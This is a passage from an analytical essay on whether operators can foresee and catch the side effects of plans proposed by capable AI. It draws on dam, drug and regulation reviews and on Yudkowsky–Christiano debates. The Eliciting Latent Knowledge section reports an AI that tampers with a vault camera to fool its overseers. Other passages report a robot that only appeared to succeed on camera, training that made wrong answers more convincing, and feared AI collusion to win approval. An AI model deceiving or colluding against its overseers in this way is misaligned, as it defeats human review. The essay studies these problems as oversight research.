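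Yudkowsky thought that a measure of impact might still help decide what to tell the operators, even if it was not good enough to control the AI's choices. The AI would list all the large effects it expected, largest first, so that none would surprise the operators. But a physically small effect can matter a great deal. At Southern Indian Lake, an AI that measured impact by how much matter a plan moved would have ranked the traces of mercury in the fish far below the flooded shoreline.

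Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* describes how the operators' job would change as the AI came to understand people better. An AI that knew nothing about people might propose a cancer cure that killed the patient, so the operators would have to check every effect. An AI that knew people care about health would reach an acceptable plan after fewer questions. A more advanced AI would also model its operators' beliefs and report where its own expectations differed from theirs. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to searching directly for unanticipated consequences.

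An AI's better understanding can make its operators less vigilant, a problem Yudkowsky called the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency". If 99 per cent of an AI's plans are fine, an operator who reviews 20 each working day will meet a bad one about once a week, and may have stopped reading carefully by then.

### Christiano's case for learning from rejected plans

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in Arbital's comments, doubted that researchers should try to define things like "impact" by hand. He wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects and the AI to learn from those rejections that such effects are unwelcome. He pointed out that programs that learn had a much better record than programs with hand-written rules, and said that treating the problem as one of learning would turn vague philosophical worries into technical problems that researchers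 could test. Yudkowsky was willing to see people try both approaches, but he worried that a learning system might pass every test and then fail in the first situation that mattered.

They had a similar argument about which effects an AI should flag. In the discussion of *Low impact*, Christiano imagined an AI that cannot tell which changes people care about but can recognise big ones. If 1 per cent of big changes matter, the AI can at least learn to give each big change a 1 per cent chance of mattering. It should then do no worse than an AI designed to flag big changes.

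Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can look at 440 items. If the AI ranks a catastrophic effect 1,000th on its list, they will not reach it that day. By Christiano's figure, about ten of 1,000 big changes would matter, and a team that looked at 440 of the changes at random would see four or five of those ten. But the same team could check the whole list in three days, so the difficulty is serious only if the lists are much longer or the operators let the AI act before they have finished.

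Christiano thought that asking people about every important decision would soon become impractical. He suggested that an AI could consult them on a small random share of decisions, predict their answers to the rest, and act on its predictions. He argued that this would end in catastrophe only if the AI predicted badly or if the fully supervised version would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) agreed "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he did not expect the kind of AI that people ought to build to predict reliably at the most critical moments. In his analogy, a person looks into nine of ten closed barrels and reports red balls each time. The AI reasonably predicts red balls in the tenth, but it contains white ones, and nobody will discover the error without looking inside.

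Christiano replied that most wrong predictions would do little harm. An AI does not need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its operators would not give an order that would obviously kill them. Yudkowsky feared that an AI searching for plans people would approve might find one they would approve by mistake.

Later AI systems have supported Christiano's view that an AI could recognize which side effects matter to people. Yudkowsky had imagined two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection, and asked how an AI would know that the music was worth mentioning. After the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Christiano argued that it already understood enough about what people care about to pick out effects like that. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, agreed about the music but doubted that the same ability would extend to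 explaining the consequences of difficult engineering plans. He also doubted that language models would ever program complex projects entirely on their own. Language models have since become much better programmers, which weakens his case, though writing a good program is a different skill from fully explaining its side effects.

### Effects the AI foresees and reports

When a plan has an effect that nobody asked about, a preview works best if the AI foresees the effect and reports it. The operators still have to notice it in the report, understand it and take it seriously. Written warnings about MTBE did not stop companies from adding it to petrol. If operators read about an effect and approve the plan anyway, it becomes a discounted effect, and the preview has worked even if the decision was bad.

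Grace argued that previewing an AI's plan helps its operators less often than one might hope. She considered an AI that tries to do what its operators want but does not fully understand their values. The future is complicated and a conversation is short, so the AI has to leave out almost everything. It will have dropped any plan with an effect it knows the operators would hate, and it has no reason to mention an effect if it has no idea they might mind. So the preview helps only when the AI knows that some feature might matter to people but is unsure whether they would object.

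Here is how this might work if an AI had to paint every car in one city pink. The probabilities are invented.

| Effect | AI's estimate that the operators would object | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest paint gives off poisonous fumes | 99.9% | Chooses another paint before writing the preview |
| Police records now give the wrong colour for every car | 40% | Reports the effect and asks |
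| Vintage cars lose the original paint that collectors prize | 0.1% | Leaves the effect out |

The operators would probably object to losing the vintage paint if they heard about it. The AI predicts the loss but does not recognise that it matters to anyone.

Grace's argument is convincing for a short preview by an AI that reports only what it thinks the operators might dislike, but the useful middle ground may be wider than she suggests. An AI that listed effects by size would include some that it did not know were important. Operators can also ask questions, and a collector among them might ask about vintage cars. Some effects are also good for one group and bad for another. An AI might be certain that a dam would ruin a fishery and lower the price of electricity, and certain about who would mind, but it would still need somebody to decide whether the dam was worth building.

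### Effects the AI foresees but does not report

An AI may also foresee an effect and not mention it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu studied how to extract latent knowledge, which is information that an AI uses but does not report.

In one example, an AI controls the many devices in a vault that protects a diamond. It considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera in the room would show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences stop a robber. Others let the diamond disappear and tamper with the camera so it still shows a diamond. People cannot follow the actions, and the predicted videos from both kinds of sequence look the same.

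To predict the false video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera will stop showing the real room. If operators could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point about chess, because operators would not need to see billions of moves if they could trust the answers to a few plain questions.

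The obvious way to get truthful answers is to train a "reporter", a part added to the AI to answer questions, on simple cases where people know what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training: a "direct translator", which says what the AI's internal model represents, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video and says that.

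| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the robbery fails | Yes | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the robbery succeeds | No | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Later: the camera shows a false picture | No | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give different answers only when the evidence would fool a person, which is when the operators most need help. If the people who provide the training answers make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. An AI could therefore give false answers because it had learned to say what people would believe, without any wish to deceive them.

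Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the AI has already worked out what is happening. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they counted any plausible failure against a proposal. Extra cameras would help, though a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that produced misleading footage from all of them.

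A comment on Arbital describes a similar case with a real robot, which the roboticist Chelsea Finn and colleagues trained to put a block into a slot and to recognise success through its cameras. The robot held the block where it appeared to be in the slot, although it was far from the slot. Adding data about the position of the robot's joints seems to have fixed the problem. The case shows that a system can appear to succeed on camera without doing its task, but not that the robot had information showing it had failed, since it may have had no internal record of where the block really was.

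The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists among its honourable mentions a proposal that uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical videos. The diamond is safe in one world, while in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. ARC considered none of the entries a full solution, and its researchers later turned to a more mathematical approach, which tries to detect when an AI produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason.

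Others have tried to read knowledge directly from language models. In 2023 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They looked for the right answer in the models' internal activity with a simple statistical probe. On their measure of accuracy, the best probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful answers, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had planted the mistakes themselves. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that no method is sure to recover what a model knows when people do not know it.

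In early 2026 Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference work, still called the problem "fundamentally unsolved". That is fair if a solution must work in the worst case. But a probe that usually works could help operators, provided they did not treat a clean result as proof that the AI had told them everything.

### Effects the AI does not foresee

If the AI does not foresee an effect, even an honest preview will leave it out. A long and careful list may give false reassurance, as the pruned fault trees did. The operators might still notice the effect if they know something the AI does not, such as where people in a particular valley get their water. They could also ask which parts of the plan the AI is least able to predict, and refuse those parts or test them first.

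An online commenter named Eli sketched a more ambitious preview. The AI would generate many plans, simulate each one in detail, and rank them with a model of what people like. Users could then explore the top-ranked plans on every timescale, while the AI pointed out the parts that, according to its model, would upset them most. Eli saw that the model might lack some important part of what people care about, so the AI could rank a terrible plan highly and not flag the terrible part. As partial remedies, Eli suggested having teams of users spend a very long time exploring the simulations and favoring reversible plans.

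Letting many people explore the simulation would help if it contained an effect whose importance the AI had not recognised. For example, a user might walk through the pink city, find a ruined vintage car and complain. Exploration would not help if the simulation was wrong. If an AI planning the Southern Indian Lake diversion did not know that flooded soil releases mercury, its simulated fish would contain no mercury, however many people inspected them.

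## Do the records of human plans carry over to plans made by a capable AI?

Operators who approve an AI's plans would be doing roughly what reviewers of dams, drugs and regulations have long done. One could argue from the older records that they would overlook at least as much:

1. Experts who review human plans sometimes miss major effects.
2. Operators would judge an AI's plans with the same abilities as those experts.
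3. The effects of an AI's plans would be at least as hard to foresee as the effects of human plans.
4. Operator review alone would therefore miss major effects at least as often.

There is little doubt that experts miss major effects, but how often depends on the field. About one new drug in seven gains a boxed warning after approval, whereas fewer than one in a hundred of the biological control agents released against weeds did significant harm to other plants. Saying that an AI's operators would miss major effects "at least as often" as human reviewers means little until someone decides which of these reviewers the operators resemble.

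The argument also relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that an AI would propose plans with hidden harms about as often as people do. If it proposed them less often, the miss rate could be low even with careless operators. The second is that the AI's preview is no more complete than the documents human proponents write. Reviewers at Southern Indian Lake had to find out for themselves how the diversion would affect the fish. An AI that described the effects of its plans more fully would leave its operators less to find.

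### How people review an AI agent's plan

Operators may be less able to judge a plan than the experts. Drug reviewers spend months on the results of controlled trials. Someone using an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, may have only a few lines on a screen to read before deciding whether to approve its plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users judge an AI assistant's plans. The analysis covered 248 of the 347 people recruited online, excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Participants worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed and the other three were correct. Participants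 had to say whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

About half of the participants (127) could not edit the plans. Only some of these could correct the assistant while it worked, and where their figure differed from that of the rest of the 127, the table gives both as a range.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
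| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6–23% |

On average, 87 per cent of these people trusted the flawed plans, and the same share trusted the correct ones. Among all 248 participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A person's approval of a plan was therefore almost no evidence that the plan was good.

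The result is slightly less damning than it looks. The credit card plan was faulty but worked about three times in four, so trusting it was not foolish. The currency plan is a clearer failure. It never worked, because it put two transactions into one step and the assistant could perform only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but anyone who forgot it would have found the plan sensible. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so even a perfect review of the plan would not have prevented the failure.

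The other 121 participants could edit the plans, and 104 of them changed at least one. Their changes improved the currency plan a little, and the assistant then completed that task 10 to 13 per cent of the time. But the changes made all three correct plans worse on average. The success rate for the alarms fell from 89–95 per cent to 75–82 per cent. Editing also didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging whether a task had gone right.

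These participants were paid online workers who could earn five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Professional reviewers with lives or large sums of money at stake would probably be more careful. But the participants had an easier job than a reviewer looking for side effects, because they knew what the user had asked for and only had to check whether the plan would deliver it.

People also approve most of an agent's requests in real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. That does not prove they were careless. If 5 of every 100 requests were harmful, a user with that approval rate could have refused all 5 or approved them all.

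Many users eventually stop reviewing an AI agent's individual actions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to supervise code changes that are easy to undo, but it would not help with a plan whose effects appear years later.

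So today's typical operator is probably a worse reviewer than the experts who examined dams and drugs. But the most consequential plans need not have worse reviewers. A government that wanted to act on an AI's plan for a river could give it to the same hydrologists and biologists who would review a human plan, and allow them as much time as they needed.

### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

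Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people cannot check the consequences of any plan powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. In his view, such a plan would work because the AI had discovered things about the world that people did not know. If people knew enough to predict all of its effects, the AI would have to be less capable than they were in that area. He compared people checking such a plan to people in the Middle Ages who receive an accurate design for an air conditioner. They could study the whole design and still not realise that cold air would come out, because they would not know the physics it relied on.

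They could, however, build the machine and feel the cold air. Yudkowsky's example is a good reason not to rely on reading a plan, but it matters less where people can safely try the plan. Even then, a trial reveals only some effects. From the 1930s, manufacturers used gases called CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners because the gases were not flammable or poisonous. Any buyer could confirm that the machines worked, but chemists did not realize until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

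Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a related argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He expects that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer copy of a human brain, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. Plans for very hard goals usually work better if they include seizing resources and removing anyone who might interfere, and people use resources and interfere. The planner would not need to be malicious. Bensinger thinks this seems strange to us because nearly every impressive plan we have seen came from humans, who have similar values and ways of thinking.

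Whether this applies to real AI systems depends on how much their plans resemble human ones. Bensinger thinks current methods are on course to produce something closer to the random plan. Christiano thinks it quite possible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and will do science in ways people recognise. If so, their plans would be more familiar than Bensinger fears, and reviewers' experience with human plans would be more useful.

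In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also called the claim that people could not check a decisive plan "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. When readers asked for examples, he mentioned recognising a good computer science paper, confirming that a theory in physics fits the evidence, and testing whether a new chip works. In mathematics, AI systems have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and a simple program can check such a proof line by line if it is in a suitable formal language.

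Checking can still go wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Checking a plan can also be too hard for the people who have to do it, even if it is easier than devising one. For example, someone who could never design a jet engine might find it far easier to inspect one but still miss a crack.

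In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, says he thinks most of the difference between his expectations and Christiano's comes from their disagreement about how easy checking is. One of his examples is again the air conditioner. A portable model with a single hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. The buyer notices the cold air from the machine but may never notice the warm air coming in. A commenter on the post objected that learning more about popular products mostly reveals good features that buyers had overlooked.

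According to the same discussion, computer scientists often believe that checking is easier because they have spent a lot of time on a class of problems called NP, for which one can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. Checking is easy for these problems by definition, which does not show that it is easy for others.

If someone suggests that flooding a lakeshore will put mercury in the fish, a chemist can test the idea with soil in a tank of water. Nobody can test in a similar way the claim that the flooding will have no other serious effect, because that would require ruling out every possibility, including ones no one has thought of. Most of Christiano's examples concern whether a thing works, and he is probably right that people can often check that, even for a plan they could not have made. The evidence from dams suggests that checking whether a plan has omitted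 any serious effects is much harder.

Christiano also argued that someone who tries to make a chip that looks useful will usually make a useful one, because a convincing fake would be harder to build. This is reasonable for chips, which customers can test, but less reassuring about side effects, because leaving a harm out of a description is usually easier than preventing it.

A plan that an AI selects from a huge number of options may also differ from the plans that human reviewers have seen. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to dispose of a factory's waste, and the 10 cheapest save money by letting it seep into groundwater that nobody monitors. A company that considers five options at random has about a 5 per cent chance of including one of those 10. An AI that compares all 1,000 on cost will choose one of them unless it also counts the damage. The more options it searches, the more likely it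 is to find one that looks excellent because of something the comparison leaves out. If the AI does count the damage, the same wide search could find a safer plan than any person would have thought of.

Something similar can happen when developers train an AI to win approval. In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, people had three to ten minutes to check a language model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. Rewarding the model for answers people were likely to approve did not make it more accurate, but it made its wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. The evaluators had little time and the answers were short, but the experiment still gives developers a direct reason not to train an AI on whether operators approve its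 plans.

### Small and familiar tasks

Most tasks that people give to AI agents have little in common with a plan to copy a brain. A person who asks an agent to correct a spreadsheet can try the change on a copy, look at the result and undo it. Thousands of people have made similar changes before, so the usual side effects are known. The people affected are often the ones who asked for the change, and they find out quickly if it goes wrong. These advantages, which a dam lacks, make the consequences of an AI's plan for such tasks easier to foresee than those of the plans in the audits.

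Reviewers of insects for weed control did well partly because they knew the main danger and had a direct test for it. Operators could be in a similar position with many office tasks. If the danger is that an agent will email the wrong people, for example, they can check the list of addresses.

A routine request can still have an unusual effect. Suppose an operator asks an agent to free some space on a company's computers, and the agent proposes to delete 4,000 files that nobody has opened for a year. One of them might be the only copy of a record that the accountants need every second year, and someone reading the plan would have no reason to notice it among the others.

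People do not necessarily check a plan well just because it is simple enough to check. The currency exchange in the study by He and colleagues involved only two transactions, and at least 80 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan still trusted it. The argument from past reviews is therefore most convincing for large, unusual plans. For small tasks, the main danger is probably that operators approve plans without paying attention, rather than that they cannot foresee the effects.

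### Can AI help operators find what is missing?

Operators could also ask another AI to look for problems. Christiano expected AI systems to become at least slightly useful for criticising ideas well before they could double the pace of AI research. If he is right, operators could have help that past reviewers lacked.

The most encouraging evidence comes from forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The Forecasting Research Institute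 reached a similar conclusion in a separate comparison with people who have outstanding forecasting records, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

An AI could therefore probably give operators useful probabilities for a list of effects. But in these contests, someone has already written the questions. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. Forecasters might have done quite well at Southern Indian Lake if someone had asked them whether mercury in the pike would exceed the marketing limit within ten years.

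Tests of how well models predict the effects of policies have a similar limitation. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, many of which tested how a message changed people's opinions. Its predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects, at 0.85, but the researchers told the model which outcome to predict. To test whether a model can predict a side effect, researchers would have to give it only the policy and have it name the outcomes. They would also need policies whose effects appeared after the model's training ended, since the training data of any current model includes accounts of MTBE in wells.

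Judging whole plans seems harder for AI than answering specific questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and gave one proposal at least two points more than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

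The margin of error was about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing, but it was probably worse than the researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the scores measure only agreement with experts.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on the 74 pairs where the two proposals came from different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. This would be a serious weakness in a reviewer of plans. The diversion at Southern Indian Lake, for example, was a very good answer to the question of how to generate more electricity, but it also had consequences that its planners did not anticipate.

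The work of Baig and colleagues also suggests a simple improvement that needs no AI. Estimated agreement among the researchers rose from 53 to 68 per cent when they discussed their scores and only the confident judgements were kept. The discussion sometimes revealed that one person had misread the proposal.

Models do better when the task is to design a study. In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at designing experiments, the best model beat the experts' baseline. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If the same is true of reviewing plans, an AI could be very good at working out how to test for mercury but less good at realizing that mercury might be a problem. None of these tests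 measured that directly.

In other experiments, researchers have asked models to find faults, which is closer to what an operator needs. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed people summaries of texts with a model's criticisms, and the people found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did without help. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone.

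Having an AI suggest omitted effects makes the search for them manageable, because operators can consider each suggestion even though they cannot confirm that a list of effects is complete. However, false alarms take up time and may lead operators to ignore the suggestions.

The benefit also depends on whether the AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the operators. Suppose operators miss 10 per cent of major effects and an AI reviewer would catch 70 per cent of those. Together they would miss 3 per cent. But if the effects that operators miss are mostly ones that no scientist has yet discovered, the AI might catch hardly any of them. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the plan, particularly if the same company trained both on much the same text. Yudkowsky feared that sufficiently capable AIs would cooperate to get a harmful plan approved.

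Adding more AI reviewers does not always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots, presumably because the weaker bots lowered the average. Weak reviewers should matter less when the task is to suggest possible harms, because operators can discard a bad suggestion without losing the good ones.

### What happens after many approvals

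An AI could produce plans much faster than any power company or drug manufacturer. Even if each plan were fairly safe, operators who approved many of them would probably approve a bad one eventually.

In the study by Downing and colleagues, companies withdrew 3 of the 222 drugs for safety reasons. If AI plans failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 approvals would be 1 − (219/222)⁵⁰, or about 49 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

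| Chance of failure for each plan | 10 approvals | 50 approvals | 500 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 4 in 512 (significant harm from agents released against weeds) | 8% | 32% | 98% |
| 3 in 222 (drugs withdrawn for safety) | 13% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 7 (drugs given a new boxed warning) | 79% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The borrowed rates are only illustrations. A drug reaches the FDA after years of laboratory work and trials in people, and millions of patients may take it before anyone discovers a harm. An AI's plan to reorganise a warehouse would get much less scrutiny but could also do much less damage. Even for drugs, three withdrawals are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4 per cent, which would put the chance of at least one failure in 50 approvals between 14 and 87 per cent.

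Even the lowest rate in the table may not be safe. At 1 in 10,000, an organisation whose operators approved 50 plans every working day would have about a 71 per cent chance of at least one serious failure in a year of 250 working days.

The assumption that plans fail independently is also doubtful. If one AI wrote all 50 plans, a single false belief could affect every one of them. In the extreme case, either all 50 fail or none do, and the chance of any failure is 1.4 per cent, the same as for a single plan. The average number of failures is about 0.7 for every 50 approvals, whether or not the failures are independent. But if they are independent, operators who see one plan go wrong may have time to change how they review the next. If the operators have already approved 50 plans with the same hidden fault, the first visible failure may come too late to stop the others.

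## What limits the damage when review has missed something?

A missed effect does less harm if somebody notices it early and can still stop the plan. Medicine probably does best at this, because companies test a drug on a few people before giving it to many, and can take it off the market later. Environmental authorities attach conditions to permits and ask for monitoring, but researchers often find that the monitoring is neglected. Agencies sometimes schedule a later review of a regulation, but seldom measure all its effects. An AI's operators could use versions of all these safeguards.

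### Giving a new drug to one person first

Companies usually test a drug on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, before starting the main trials. If the drug seriously harms a large share of the people who take it, the company should find out while few have taken it.

In 2006 six volunteers received the experimental drug TGN1412 about ten minutes apart, and all of them fell ill. European guidelines of 2007 and 2017 then made "sentinel dosing" standard in first trials in humans. One volunteer receives the drug, often alongside another who receives a placebo, and staff watch for reactions, commonly for at least a day, before giving the drug to anyone else. They review the results again before raising the dose.

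With TGN1412, this would have meant one injured man instead of six. It works less well for harms that affect only some people. A drug that harms one person in six would leave the first volunteer unharmed five times out of six.

Sentinel dosing also fails if the harm appears only after the staff have stopped waiting. In January 2016 six volunteers at a clinic in Rennes, France, were taking 50 milligrams a day of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. Another 84 people had already taken smaller total amounts without serious trouble. One of the six went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and the next morning staff gave the other five another dose. The man in hospital died a week after he was admitted, and four of the other five had neurological symptoms. If any hospital admission had automatically halted the trial, those five would have received five doses instead of six.

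After approving a medicine, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report harms. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that typically only about 6 per cent of adverse reactions were reported to the authorities. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and found that the first withdrawal came a median of six years after the first report of harm. But once sales stop, most patients soon stop taking the medicine.

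### Monitoring a mine and an oil platform

A permit for a mine or a dam may limit pollution and require the owner to monitor certain effects. Specialists call the work after approval "follow-up". Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, in *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, write that official follow-up of individual projects is often criticized as neglected or poorly developed. Academics have long audited projects, but their audits are not part of the formal process and do not oblige anyone to act.

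A project can have a monitoring programme and still lack the data to check most of its forecasts, as *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) shows. The Hibernia offshore oil project, which Canada approved in 1986, had a monitoring programme to check the forecasts of its social and economic effects. Auditors later found 86 forecasts that were relevant and specific enough to test. Nobody had collected data on 67 of them, and the data on another 11 were inadequate, so the auditors could check only eight. One of the larger errors they found was in employment, which reached 4,019 in the peak year against a forecast of 2,265.

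After more than a decade of monitoring at the Rabbit Lake uranium mine in northern Saskatchewan, a review panel had few comparable data on how the mine affected fish, which mattered a great deal to people living nearby. The owner, Cameco, had reported about 7,000 samples of air, water, sediment, plants and fish, but the procedure for testing fish had changed three times in the 1980s, and quality problems had made the data from 1989 and 1990 unusable. In 1986 nobody could find the vegetation plots that the monitors had marked out in 1979.

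Noble and Storey proposed that follow-up should check whether a project has met its environmental objectives, instead of whether each forecast was accurate. This could help catch effects that the forecasts omitted. At Southern Indian Lake, someone checking the forecasts would have measured the whitefish catch, while someone checking whether people could still safely eat the fish would have had a reason to test for mercury. Noble and Storey also suggested treating measures against harm as experiments, which managers revise when monitoring shows that they don't work. Making those revisions requires an authority that can still change the permit.

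### Regulations with a review date

Since 1980 American law has required agencies to review, within ten years, any rule with a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small organisations. The agency considers whether the rule is still needed, what complaints it has drawn and whether it overlaps with other rules, but can answer these questions without measuring the rule's effects.

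An expiry date puts more pressure on the government. Many Australian federal regulations lapse about ten years after registration unless the government remakes or extends them. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar policy, under which most of its regulations would expire unless it reviewed them in time. It withdrew the policy in 2022, before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken so much staff time. Automatic expiry can also end a useful rule when an agency misses a deadline.

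Neither kind of deadline produces the data needed for a full evaluation after the fact. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study when they adopt a rule, choosing the outcomes, methods and data in advance. They warn that a thorough evaluation will usually be difficult without such a plan. Even with a plan, an agency might measure only the effects it had already thought of. A plan for the American petrol rule would probably have covered smog and fuel prices, but perhaps not the contamination of wells.

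### Four conditions for catching a miss in time

Safeguards after approval work best when the harm appears soon and people can detect it, trace it to the plan, and reverse it. Reversing it means both stopping the cause and undoing the damage, and one can be much harder than the other.

| Condition | Mercury from a reservoir | Heart attacks from rofecoxib | MTBE from petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable? | Only by testing fish | Only by comparing large groups of patients | Yes, by taste, smell or a water test |
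| Soon enough? | Within a few years | Within months for some patients | Often years, because the fuel must leak and reach a well |
| Traceable? | Yes, if someone measured the fish before the flooding | Hardly ever in a single patient | Yes, to petrol, but not always to one tank |
| Can people stop the cause? | Not easily once the land is flooded | Yes, by stopping sales | Yes, by changing the fuel |
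| Can people undo the damage? | Levels fall over 10 to 35 years | Not for patients who died | Slowly and at great expense |

Rofecoxib was the easiest of these to stop, although its harm was the hardest to detect. MTBE was easy to detect in water, but Congress kept the oxygen requirement for nine years after Santa Monica closed its wells. The city resumed using its main polluted wellfield only around the end of 2010, several years after refiners had stopped using MTBE.

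TGN1412 met the first three conditions almost perfectly, but doctors had no simple way to remove the antibody from the men's blood. When nobody can reverse a harm, the best protection is to expose very few people to begin with.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem with correcting mistakes. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time traffic and exhaust fumes had become worse problems, people had arranged cities and jobs around cars.

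Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, since he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A large dam is a poor choice by this standard, because the owner spends most of the money before it produces any power. Several small power stations, built one after another, would give the owner more chances to learn. But they might cost more or do more damage in total, so being easy to correct can't be the only consideration.

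Southern Indian Lake fits the dilemma well, because the design was fixed before the main study began and scientists learned about the mercury only after the flooding. MTBE fits less well. Engineers had warned about well contamination before the 1990 law, when it would have been cheaper to choose another additive, so the people deciding lacked attention or willingness more than they lacked knowledge.

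People can also sometimes correct a missed problem fairly quickly once they know its cause. Scientists identified diclofenac as the cause of the vulture deaths in 2004, and India banned its veterinary use in 2006. The ban was easier because farmers had another painkiller that did not harm vultures. Vulture numbers have not returned to their old level.

An AI could make the dilemma worse by acting fast. A construction company takes years to build a dam, but software can change millions of accounts in minutes, which leaves little time to learn anything while change is still easy.

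### Trying an AI's plan on a small scale

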